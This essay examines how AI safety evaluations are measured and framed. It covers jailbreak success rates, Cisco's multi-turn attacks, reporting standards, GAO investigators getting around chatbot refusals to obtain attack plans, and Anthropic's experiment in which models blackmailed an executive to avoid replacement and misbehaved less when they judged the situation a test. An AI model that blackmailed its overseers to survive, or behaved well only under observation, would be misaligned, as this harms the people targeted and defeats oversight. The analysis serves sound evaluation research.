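This can happen because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If every request instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the rate for one try is also 20%, but practically every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries. More varied answers moved the models some way from the first pattern towards the second. The formula therefore works only when applied to each request separately. Putting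 a model's average rate into it overstates the danger of repeated tries, unless all the requests are equally hard.

Simply repeating a harmful request is hard to beat as an attack. As the first section noted, 83% of Chu and colleagues' unaltered requests drew at least one harmful answer from Llama 2 7B Chat in 50 tries. The best of the 17 jailbreaks they had tested on that model scored 88%, also counting success in any of about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The graders differed, so the five-point gap means little, and the 83% required an unusual setting that consumer chatbot users normally can't choose. Still, researchers who present an elaborate attack should show that it works better than repeating the request.

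The rate a reader needs depends on the risk. For weapon recipes, it is the rate over many tries, because an attacker needs only one good answer. A company that wants to know how often its customers will see hateful text needs the rate for single answers.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires the two percentages to estimate quantities worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another fails this condition however many patients take part, and so does comparing 89% with 31%. Measurement validity requires each percentage to be a good estimate of its own quantity, which depends on the prompts and the grader. Chu and colleagues' figure for political activities fails this condition, because complying with most of the requests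 wouldn't clearly have broken the policy.

Treating every model identically is not enough to meet these conditions, because a grader can make different errors on different models, as the section on grading explained. HarmBench found that attack success rates fell when models produced longer answers, and it standardized the length to make results comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that length was the real problem, because extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. The grader was probably making different errors on long and short answers. Standardizing the length may therefore leave the grader's errors in place.

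A comparison that doesn't meet these conditions can still be right if the gap is as large as the one between the two attacks in Wan and colleagues' experiment, which no plausible correction would reverse.

### Fifteen models and two tests

Changing the form of a test can also change how the models rank. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 proprietary models for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. In one test, each model received 2,006 single messages. In the other, an attacker could adapt to the model's replies over a conversation. The single-message rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and the conversation rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. These eight models show the pattern (the single-message rates for the Nova models are calculated from the differences that Conley and Chang report).

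| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.91% | 30.85% |

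A buyer who saw only the single-message results would choose GPT-5.4 over Nova 2 Lite. But Nova 2 Lite did best in the conversation test, with the lowest rate of all 15 models. Eight models' rates differed by more than 15 points between the two tests.

Cisco's single-message and conversation tests must differ in more than the number of messages, so Conley and Chang's "ninefold increase" does not show that a conversation makes GPT-5.4 nine times as vulnerable. Nova Micro's attack success rate was 34 points lower in conversations than with single messages. That could hardly have happened if each conversation had begun with one of the single messages and a harmful answer at any point had counted as a success. The tests may also differ in what the attackers asked for, which tactics they used or how Cisco counted successes.

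The conversation rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations in which the model gave way. Each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 11%. If the attacks succeeded independently of one another, about 43% of conversations included a success. If the successes were all in the same few conversations, the share would be closer to 11%. A reader who takes 11% for the share of conversations could therefore underestimate that share by a factor of about four.

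Comparing models within one test is safer, since each model faced the same kind of attack under the same counting rule. But the conversation test included only about 466 attacks per model, and attacks in the same conversation are probably alike. That sample is large enough to distinguish Gemini 3 Pro from GPT-5.4, but too small to rank GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) against GPT-5.4 Nano (12.61%). Results by subject are even less reliable because most rest on five attacks per model. Conley and Chang tell readers not to treat them as precise.

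It is harder to judge whether the rates are valid. Conley and Chang took the success labels from an existing Cisco dataset without regrading the answers, and they don't report how many labels came from people or how often the graders agreed. They also chose prompts partly because those prompts tended to succeed. The study is good evidence that a single-message score poorly predicts how safely a model behaves in conversation, but weaker evidence that any particular model gives harmful help 73% or 88% of the time, especially since Cisco tested models without the filters that a finished product may have.

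### Missing information

Readers can only catch problems like these if the report includes the details. The margin of error is among the easiest to include, and without it readers can't tell from the percentages whether a gap could be chance. In the example of models A and B, the gap between 6% and 12% has a 95% margin of about 5.6 points either way, so model A probably does give fewer harmful answers. With 50 requests per model instead of 200, the same gap would have a margin of about 11 points and could easily be chance.

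Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences up to 2024 in *Measuring what Matters*. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. While 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, the team judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did.

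The review covers tests of all kinds, including reasoning and programming. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks, or about 36, concerned alignment, the category that includes harmlessness, so the 16% describes benchmarks in general rather than safety evaluations. Bean and colleagues do note, however, that alignment benchmarks often have contested definitions. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, averaging .52 after correcting for chance (1 is perfect) when two of them coded the same 46 papers.

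The choice of grader can reverse which of two models looks safer, and a paper that doesn't name its grader can hide this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that tested one attack on two Anthropic models and graded the results in two ways. A rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Andriushchenko and colleagues published both sets of figures. Had they published only one set without naming the grader, one model would have looked clearly safer, and readers wouldn't have known that the ranking depended on the grader.

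Settings can matter as much. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a conversation rate of 88% with its reasoning mode off and 43% with it on, so a figure for "Grok 4.1 Fast" is ambiguous unless the mode is given. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Conley and Chang found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of variation. A company can also change a model, its filters or its instructions without changing the product's name. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, therefore recommends that every claim include the date of access, the exact version of the model, its settings, whatever is known about its safeguards, and whether anyone has reproduced the result since the last update.

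Sometimes reports omit whole tests. For *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project from 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues checked whether developers or benchmark makers had published results for 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks. Their table lists 17 of the 120 possible results as complete and current. Three of the 24 models had such a result on HarmBench. Developers had tested their models in other ways, but a reader comparing two companies' models would seldom have found the same test in both reports. Kaiyom and colleagues then ran all five benchmarks on all 24 models themselves.

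The formula for repeated tries also applies when developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally safe one on ten independent tests, and each model is equally likely to win each test. The chance that the developer's model wins at least one is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. A report that includes only the wins would be misleading even though every result in it was accurate. Researchers who invent attacks can do the same by trying many models and reporting only the models on which the attack worked. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that selective reporting may affect attack papers as well as developers' reports, and that the bias need not always run in the same direction.

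### Before and after safeguards

Developers can test a model before adding safeguards, to learn what it is capable of, or afterwards, to learn what it will do for a user who asks. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, argue that developers should publish both kinds of result and that most publish only one. By their account, OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported only what a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3.5 could do, without defining the term, and Google reported only how Gemini 1.5 performed with safeguards. Meta said it had tested Llama 3.1 and found no meaningful uplift, but gave few other details. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

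To show why both are necessary, Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on chemistry questions that test for dangerous knowledge but are too mild to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% of the mild questions correctly, so they were equally worrying by that measure. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15%. Gemini answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly. A report limited to compliance would therefore have made o1 and Gemini look alike, although someone who got past o1's safeguards would have had more knowledgeable help with chemistry.

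Bowen and colleagues call this an illustration and admit that their cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on knowledge, so a cut-off of 50% would have moved it from the less capable group to the more capable one. They also had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute.

Their survey of companies was already dated when FAR.AI posted it in July 2025. They wrote that OpenAI had yet to publish a system card for o3, but the card had appeared in April. Practice has also changed since then. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives two harmful-answer rates, although neither includes the company's live monitoring. Chang told Help Net Security that such added layers reduce risk without eliminating it. That is surely right, but buyers also need to know how much the layers reduce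 risk, and they can't learn that from a rate for the bare model.

### Reporting standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts. Under these criteria, a developer should report the number of questions, an example question, how it graded the answers, and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders. It should identify the exact model and the safeguards active during the test, and give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It should also compare the model with human experts where possible, and state what result would have changed its conclusion.

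The other document, *Best Practice* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies representing nine countries and the European Union that was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests. The network tells them to use the same graders and scoring rules for every model, though prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. Evaluators should report uncertainty, record whether safeguards were on or off, and explain how many tries they allowed and how they combined the results. They should also check any grading model against human judgements on a representative sample. Before the final run, they should refine their prompts on a separate set of questions, since otherwise the prompts may happen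 to suit the questions they report.

These requirements would expose most of the problems in this section. Readers would notice if an evaluator who followed the network's advice compared 89% over 392 tries with 31% for single tries. But neither document covers the figures that the public sees most often. McCaslin and colleagues cover only chemical and biological benchmarks, and the network explicitly leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of refusal and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could therefore publish a bare attack success rate without departing from either document, although most of the advice would apply equally well to such rates.

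In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM criteria to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found patchy compliance. They counted 23 criteria, because some of the 28 are alternatives. At least one report fully met eight of these for at least one test, and reports met another eight only in part. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, describing in full how the developer got the best performance out of the model, and stating what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

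Individual tests scored lower than that combined total. The best-reported test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven developers, credits Anthropic's chemical and biological testing of Opus 4 with a "high level of detail". Both assessments can be right, because a report can be detailed by industry standards and still omit half of what a reader needs.

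Two of the gaps changed what readers would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct option. When the test's makers ran a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have mistaken the limits of the easier version for a lack of improvement. OpenAI did nothing improper, since it disclosed which version it used and the makers recommended the harder one only after the o3 report came out. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the experts had faced a harder version of one test.

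All three researchers also helped write STREAM, and they applied it to reports published before it existed. They let the companies comment on the grades and concede that other people might grade differently. They also chose companies that already published unusually detailed reports, so the rest of the industry was probably further behind. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time, and the 2026 cards described in the first section include some of the information STREAM's criteria cover, such as Anthropic's margins of error. Some developers therefore disclose more now, but these examples don't establish how many of the 23 criteria a current card would meet.

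Even when a developer meets every reporting criterion, readers must still judge the test and the score. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their criteria assess the reporting and not the test, so a developer could meet them all while describing a worthless test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a way to summarise published results and show how completely evaluators have reported them, leaves open whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and on the country's law.

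### Proof that a fault exists

Many red teamers could reply that they never meant to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and they don't apply their conditions to red teaming that aims only at an "existence proof", a clear example of the model doing something dangerous. If a developer claims that its model never explains how to make a nerve agent, a single correct explanation refutes the claim. The red team needs someone qualified to confirm that the explanation is correct, but it doesn't need a representative set of prompts or a margin of error.

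Failing to find a fault proves much less than finding one. If the 6,700 prompts that 10a Labs tried without success on Claude Fable 5.1 were a random sample of the attacks that matter, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.045%, or four to five successes in 10,000 attempts. But attackers don't choose their methods at random, and one who thought of something the firm hadn't tried might succeed every time.

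The defence fails once a red team compares models. If testers find 12 faults in one model and three in another, they may have spent longer on the first or had better access to it. *EvalSafetyGap* argues that when outsiders can examine a model more freely, a larger number of known failures may only show that the model is easier to test. A model with published weights could then look less safe than a rival that outsiders can test very little.

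Even a developer who only wants to fix a fault needs to measure how often it occurs. Suppose an attack works on one try in 50, and the developer changes the model, repeats the attack 50 times and gets no harmful answer. If the change did nothing, that would still happen about 36% of the time. The developer would need about 150 tries without a harmful answer to be reasonably confident that the change had made a difference.

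## How framing shapes a finding

A report can disclose everything readers need and still mislead them. Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot 100 questions about medicines and finds 20 of the answers harmful. Readers may assume that the questions were ordinary, even though the evaluator wrote all 100 to provoke mistakes. The evaluator may also write that the chatbot "endangers patients", although 80 of the answers were safe.

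Framing is the choice of test set-up and wording that shapes what readers think a finding shows. The set-up can change the model's answers and therefore its score, while the wording used to report the score changes only what people conclude from it.

Anyone with an evaluation's files could expose an error or a fabrication by counting again, but a recount wouldn't expose framing, because the original count was correct. An evaluator who counts 30 harmful answers when there were 20 has made an error, and one who reports 100 questions after asking 60 has fabricated data.

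Wording alone can have a large effect. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72% chose the first programme when it was described as saving 200 people for certain, but only 22% chose it when it was described as one under which 400 people would die for certain.

### Leading questions about health

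In 2026, the medical journal *BMJ Open* published a test of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, on subjects such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. The researchers asked each chatbot 50 questions, and experts rated about half of the 250 answers problematic. They rated about a fifth of all the answers highly problematic.

The researchers deliberately used leading questions, which push the chatbot towards bad advice. An invented example is "Which vitamins cure flu?", which assumes that some vitamins do. To answer it well, a chatbot must reject the assumption, which is harder than answering "Do any vitamins cure flu?"

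Companies objected that such questions were unrealistic, and the researchers replied that people do ask them. Both sides have a point. The reply justifies including the questions in a test of health advice, but it doesn't show that they make up most of what people ask. The result could be read as "chatbots get health questions wrong half the time" only if they did.

Suppose a chatbot gives problematic answers to 50% of leading questions and 10% of neutral ones. If 5% of real questions are leading, the overall rate is 12% (0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 10). If 40% are leading, it is 26%. The dispute is therefore partly about how many real questions are leading, which a company could measure in a random sample of its conversations and publish.

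The rate for leading questions is useful in itself because people who already believe that vitamins cure flu are more likely to ask the leading version, and a bad answer could hurt them most. Evaluators could learn more by asking every question in both leading and neutral forms. If the chatbot did equally badly on the neutral questions, the companies' objection would fail. If it did much better, readers would know that its weakness was agreeing with the user.

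### An executive with a secret

A single phrase in a health question can lead a chatbot toward a particular answer. Evaluators who test whether models misbehave when acting on their own often have to invent an entire situation, as Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic did in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which became one of the most widely reported safety tests of that year.

Researchers told a model that it was an email assistant at an invented company, gave it a business goal and let it read the company's messages. The model could learn from these messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. It could then send emails. The researchers counted how often it tried to stop the replacement by threatening to reveal the affair.

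The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some other models misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers tested them on an adapted version, in which OpenAI's o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and its smaller o4-mini in 1%.

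The researchers stated the main caveats themselves. They had built the scenario to leave the model few options besides failing at its goal or doing harm, whereas a real assistant could usually object or ask somebody else. They had also placed the important facts close together, which may have made the affair look like something the model was supposed to use. They knew of no model that had behaved this way in real use.

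Running a scenario 100 times gives a precise rate for that scenario. If the behaviour appears in 96 of 100 runs, the 95% interval is about 90% to 99%. But all 100 runs repeat one situation, so the interval doesn't measure how the model would behave at a different company with different emails. The researchers also tried other scenarios, including one about leaking documents, which together are better evidence that the behaviour wasn't peculiar to one story. However, they designed all the scenarios to create the same kind of conflict.

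### Lessons from ape research

A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised this field in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on AI "scheming", where a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers lived with their animals, hoped for success and collected striking stories, such as one about a chimpanzee that signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. When Herbert Terrace's team studied video of their own chimpanzee, Nim, they found that many of his signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

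Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. Researchers rely on anecdotes, often run tests without a proper control condition, and describe the results in mentalistic language, which attributes beliefs, wishes and intentions to a model. A sentence like "the model lied to protect itself" combines an observation about what the model wrote with a theory about why it wrote it, and readers may accept the theory because the observation is true.

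The complaint about anecdotes applies only weakly to the blackmail experiment, because Lynch and colleagues reported counts for every model. In a control condition, they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals but left the affair in the emails. Blackmail nearly disappeared, so the affair alone didn't prompt it.

The control without the threat doesn't show why the threat led to blackmail. The model might act to avoid being replaced, or it might continue the story as the many thrillers in its training data would. Both explanations predict blackmail when the threat is present and none when it is absent. A better control would keep the threat and the affair but add an easy, harmless way to object, such as a colleague who had asked to hear of any concerns. A model that chose blackmail only because the story offered no other option should then go to the colleague. If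 it still chose blackmail, the lack of other options would be a less plausible explanation.

Researchers who study scheming can reasonably reply that if an assistant with access to a company's email sends an executive a threat, the executive is in the same position whether or not the model wanted anything. One clear case of blackmail also shows that a model can do this, and we don't need a theory of motive to establish it.

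The reply works for the word "blackmail", because the email does threaten to reveal a secret unless the reader complies. It works less well for "self-preservation", which names a motive rather than an action. The motive matters for prediction, because a model that acts to avoid replacement should resist replacement in many situations, while one that follows familiar plots should misbehave mainly in situations that resemble those plots. Summerfield and colleagues ask for experiments that could distinguish these explanations. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or not worth studying.

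### When the model treats the test as a test

An invented situation may also look invented to the model. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use before it acted. It used blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test.

The gap is large, but the researchers didn't assign the runs to these two groups. Something else in a run, such as the line of reasoning the model happened to start with, could have influenced both its verdict on the situation and its choice of action. The model's stated verdict may also differ from whatever drove its behaviour.

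Anthropic later reported, in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), that the model often said it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity linked to that recognition, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. This is more direct evidence than the comparison of Opus 4's statements because the researchers changed the suspected cause themselves, although suppressing those patterns may have affected the model in other ways.

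A model can look safer than it is if it recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, and behaves badly in 1% of those but in 10% of situations it takes to be real. The evaluator will measure 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8%, when the rate in real use is 10%. More runs won't help, because the model would recognise most of those too.

The artificial scenario may have affected the blackmail result in two opposite ways. It may exaggerate the danger, as critics often assume it must, by forcing a choice that hardly ever arises. But the figures for Opus 4 suggest that the scenario's artificial look lowered the blackmail rate. Nobody can tell from the 96% rate how large either effect is.

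### "Failed" or "circumvented"

Some disputes about framing concern only wording. On November 18, 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse such products.

According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), GAO identified the four most used platforms and randomly assigned two to each of two scenarios. One was a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Investigators posed as ordinary users in spring 2026. GAO didn't disclose their prompts or which platform produced which plan.

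According to the summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the prompts triggered safeguards in each case, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, but investigators got around them with common techniques. All four platforms supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours.

News reports described the results as a failure of the guardrails. According to the summary line of Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026), guardrails "failed to prevent" investigators from developing the plans. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) reports that "the guardrails failed" in each of the four tests. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, took the same view in an interview quoted in FedScoop's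 *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026): "in this case, those safeguards didn't work".

Both "failed" and "triggered and were circumvented" are true descriptions of the safeguards. Safeguards are meant to keep information from the user, and in all four tests the user got it. But "failed" could lead a reader to think that someone asked for a bomb plan and received one, when the investigators had to work around refusals first. "Triggered and were circumvented" includes the refusals, but it may make the work sound harder than it was unless the writer adds that the techniques were common and that each test took less than a day.

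The word "triggered" may also give the companies too much credit. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended, and that two removed parts of the chat histories. GAO couldn't determine whether those removals were safety measures or faults. Either way, deleting an answer after the user has read it does little good, and the CCDH and CNN testers were able to save text that chatbots later withdrew.

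The Hindustan Times headline *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) goes further than "the safeguards failed". It implies that the government had set a standard and that another chatbot might have passed. GAO wanted to know whether investigators could obtain the information at all, and it set no pass mark.

The subject of the sentence matters as much as the verb. In GAO's title, covert testing "used common platforms to create viable attack plans", which implies that the testers created the plans. In Dille's headline, the platforms generated them. GAO also describes it this way in its summary, even though investigators put the plans together from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports. OpenAI complained that GAO didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's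 contributions from the investigators'. If the testers filled gaps that would have stopped a beginner, the plans are weaker evidence about what a beginner could get from the platforms.

### One test per platform

GAO tested each platform once, with one scenario. A single success in a single test is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% (one in 40) to 100%.

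The four successes in four tests don't estimate a single success rate, because the tests differed in platform and subject. Even if they had been repeats of the same test, the confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 40% to 100%. GAO also chose the platforms because they were popular, so the result is relevant to many users, but the platforms aren't a representative sample of chatbots in general.

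The results don't support a ranking of the platforms either, because all four tests ended the same way and GAO withheld the platforms' names. Even if one platform in the bombing scenario had kept refusing while both in the grid scenario complied, the difference could have come from better safeguards, from questions about explosives triggering more refusals than questions about substations, or from the investigators' poor choice of first approach. Random assignment keeps investigators from giving the easier scenario to a platform they dislike, but separating these explanations would take many tests of every platform on both scenarios. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and gave no basis for comparing platforms.

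The count also depends on what a reader takes as one test. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 responses from the testing of ChatGPT, and FedScoop reports that the company found three that fell short of its policies. ChatGPT therefore failed 0.9% of the time if each response is a test, but it failed the only test by GAO's count.

Those figures use different definitions as well as different units. OpenAI judged the responses by its own policies, while GAO asked whether the information could help an attacker. For this risk, the whole test is the better unit, because an attacker needs only one good answer. Walsh said one company's representatives had pointed out that about a third of the answers to more than 300 prompts were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" he said, but he added that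 investigators had still got what they were after.

A single test can show that a harmful output is possible, and GAO's evidence for that is fairly strong. Investigators consulted experts, and a bomb squad commander told them that the explosive design would detonate, according to Cybernews. That is much better evidence than a grader's opinion that a recipe looks convincing. GAO didn't test every instruction, and it found mistakes, including inaccurate maps and overlooked barriers. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bombing plans were free of hallucinations. That is hard to reconcile with IBTimes UK's report that one proposed date didn't match a scheduled event, since only the bombing plans gave exact dates.

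Walsh concluded that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". Four tests are enough to support this conclusion, because one counterexample refutes a claim of full control. Hassan's claim that "a terrorist can log onto an AI platform" and leave with a concrete playbook within 12 hours assumes that a terrorist would do as well as GAO's investigators. GAO warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

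GAO itself made a claim that its tests can't support. Its summary concedes that the information wasn't new but adds that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The tests support only the figure of hours, because nobody attempted the same task with a search engine. Anthropic objected that GAO had no such baseline and so no measure of uplift. GAO replied, according to IBTimes UK, that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. That is a fair reason for not running the comparison, but without it GAO should have left the claim about weeks and months out of the summary.

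### Restating the finding

A reader can separate a finding from its framing by restating it as "in set-up S, *n* of *N* answers met definition D." For a test that runs over many messages, *N* counts runs or whole tests instead of answers. Any claim in the headline that does not fit this form needs separate support.

For the blackmail experiment, the sentence might read: "When emails in an invented company revealed a plan to replace Claude Opus 4 and a secret about the person responsible, and the model had few harmless ways to object, it threatened to reveal the secret in 96 of 100 runs."

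Restating a headline such as "AI will blackmail you to survive" in this way removes "to survive", because the count covers threats and not motives, and "will", because the sentence is limited to one invented company. The restated finding is still alarming, because Lynch and colleagues did not instruct the model to harm anybody, and many people would have expected its safety training to prevent the threat in any office, real or fictional.

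The GAO finding can be restated as "In covert tests in spring 2026, investigators spent less than 12 hours per platform using common methods of getting around safeguards. All four platforms supplied information that GAO and its experts judged could help someone carry out an attack."

This wording gives both the effort and the outcome, which mostly removes the argument over "failed" and "circumvented". It leaves out the contrast with weeks or months and any suggestion of a pass mark. It also shows that *N* is four, which a phrase like "all the leading chatbots" hides.

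GAO withheld its prompts so that nobody could copy them, which leaves part of S empty. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings but didn't dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which the company asked for enough detail to reproduce the results. Withholding the prompts is sensible for the public version, but readers then have to take the agency's word for how hard the investigators pushed and how much they supplied themselves.

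Restating a finding can't reveal selective reporting. A count such as "96 of 100 runs" would still be accurate even if researchers had written 30 scenarios and published only the one where the model behaved worst.

### Doubting the headline or the data

Framing added after the results are counted is a reason to distrust only the headline. A misleading headline such as "fail US safety tests" is no evidence about whether the explosive would have detonated. The same applies to most mentalistic language. If researchers write that a model "schemed" but publish the emails, readers can ignore the word and judge the emails for themselves.

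A finding based on leading questions or forced choices can still be sound if its claim is limited to those conditions. Experts may, for example, have rated the answers to leading questions accurately. Readers should be less confident when someone applies the result to ordinary questions, and the more those questions differ from the ones tested, the less confident they should be.

The count itself is doubtful if the framing affected how the evaluator produced it. A model may recognise the test and behave differently, in which case the score measures only its behaviour under observation. The evaluator may have kept changing the scenario until the model misbehaved, then reported only the last version. The graders may have known which result their employer hoped for. An undefined word such as "deceptive" in their instructions can also distort the count, even if the headline leaves the word out.

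## Whether motives should count

Readers who can't see how an evaluator produced a count often judge it by who the evaluator is. Many people would believe a harm rate of 40% more readily from a university than from the filter company in the first section's example, even if both published the same words. The company has a conflict of interest, meaning a stake in the result that could bias how it designs, runs or reports the test. People disagree about whether that stake should change what a reader believes.

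### Data and reports

According to the argument against discounting, a test is good evidence if its prompts represent the requests people send and its grader applies the definition correctly. The evaluator's motives change neither of these facts, so the same prompts, answers and grades would support the same conclusion whoever collected them. On this view, a reader who discounts a result because of who produced it commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained their experiments.

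The argument for discounting an evaluation because of the evaluator's motives is that readers can't see many of the decisions behind it. A report may leave out which prompts the evaluator dropped, how often it rewrote the grader's instructions, why it stopped testing when it did, and which tests it ran but didn't report. People's interests influence decisions like these, sometimes without their noticing. What an evaluator stood to gain is therefore some evidence about how it made them.

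Both arguments can be right, because one is about data and the other is about reports. If a reader had the full record of everything the evaluator did, the motive would add nothing:

P(unsafe | full record, motive) = P(unsafe | full record)

Statisticians say that the record of an evaluation "screens off" the motive, meaning that the motive adds no information about the result once the full record is known. A published report contains only part of the record, so the motive can still matter. Readers should discount a result for motive less as the evaluator publishes more, but the discount will rarely reach zero, since even complete files from one test can't show whether the evaluator ran others.

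Kekulé's benzene ring is a poor analogy for most safety evaluations, because other chemists could test the ring themselves, while readers of a safety report usually have to take some of it on trust.

### The same alarm from two evaluators

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is unsafe, and a neutral evaluator then publishes an alarming report. An evaluator of this kind would publish such a report with probability 0.8 if the model were unsafe and 0.1 if it were safe. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, yields:

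P(unsafe | alarm) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77

Now suppose the report comes from an evaluator who gains from alarm, and who would publish it with probability 0.9 if the model were unsafe and 0.4 if it were safe. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.27 / 0.55, or 0.49, that the model is unsafe. The table also shows this probability for a reassuring report from each evaluator.

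| Evaluator | Report | Chance of this report if unsafe | Chance if safe | Reader's new probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Alarming | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Gains from alarm | Alarming | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Neutral | Reassuring | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Gains from alarm | Reassuring | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

An alarm from the interested evaluator is weaker evidence that a model is unsafe, because it is much more likely to be false. A neutral evaluator is eight times as likely to raise an alarm about an unsafe model as about a safe one, but the interested evaluator is only 2.25 times as likely.

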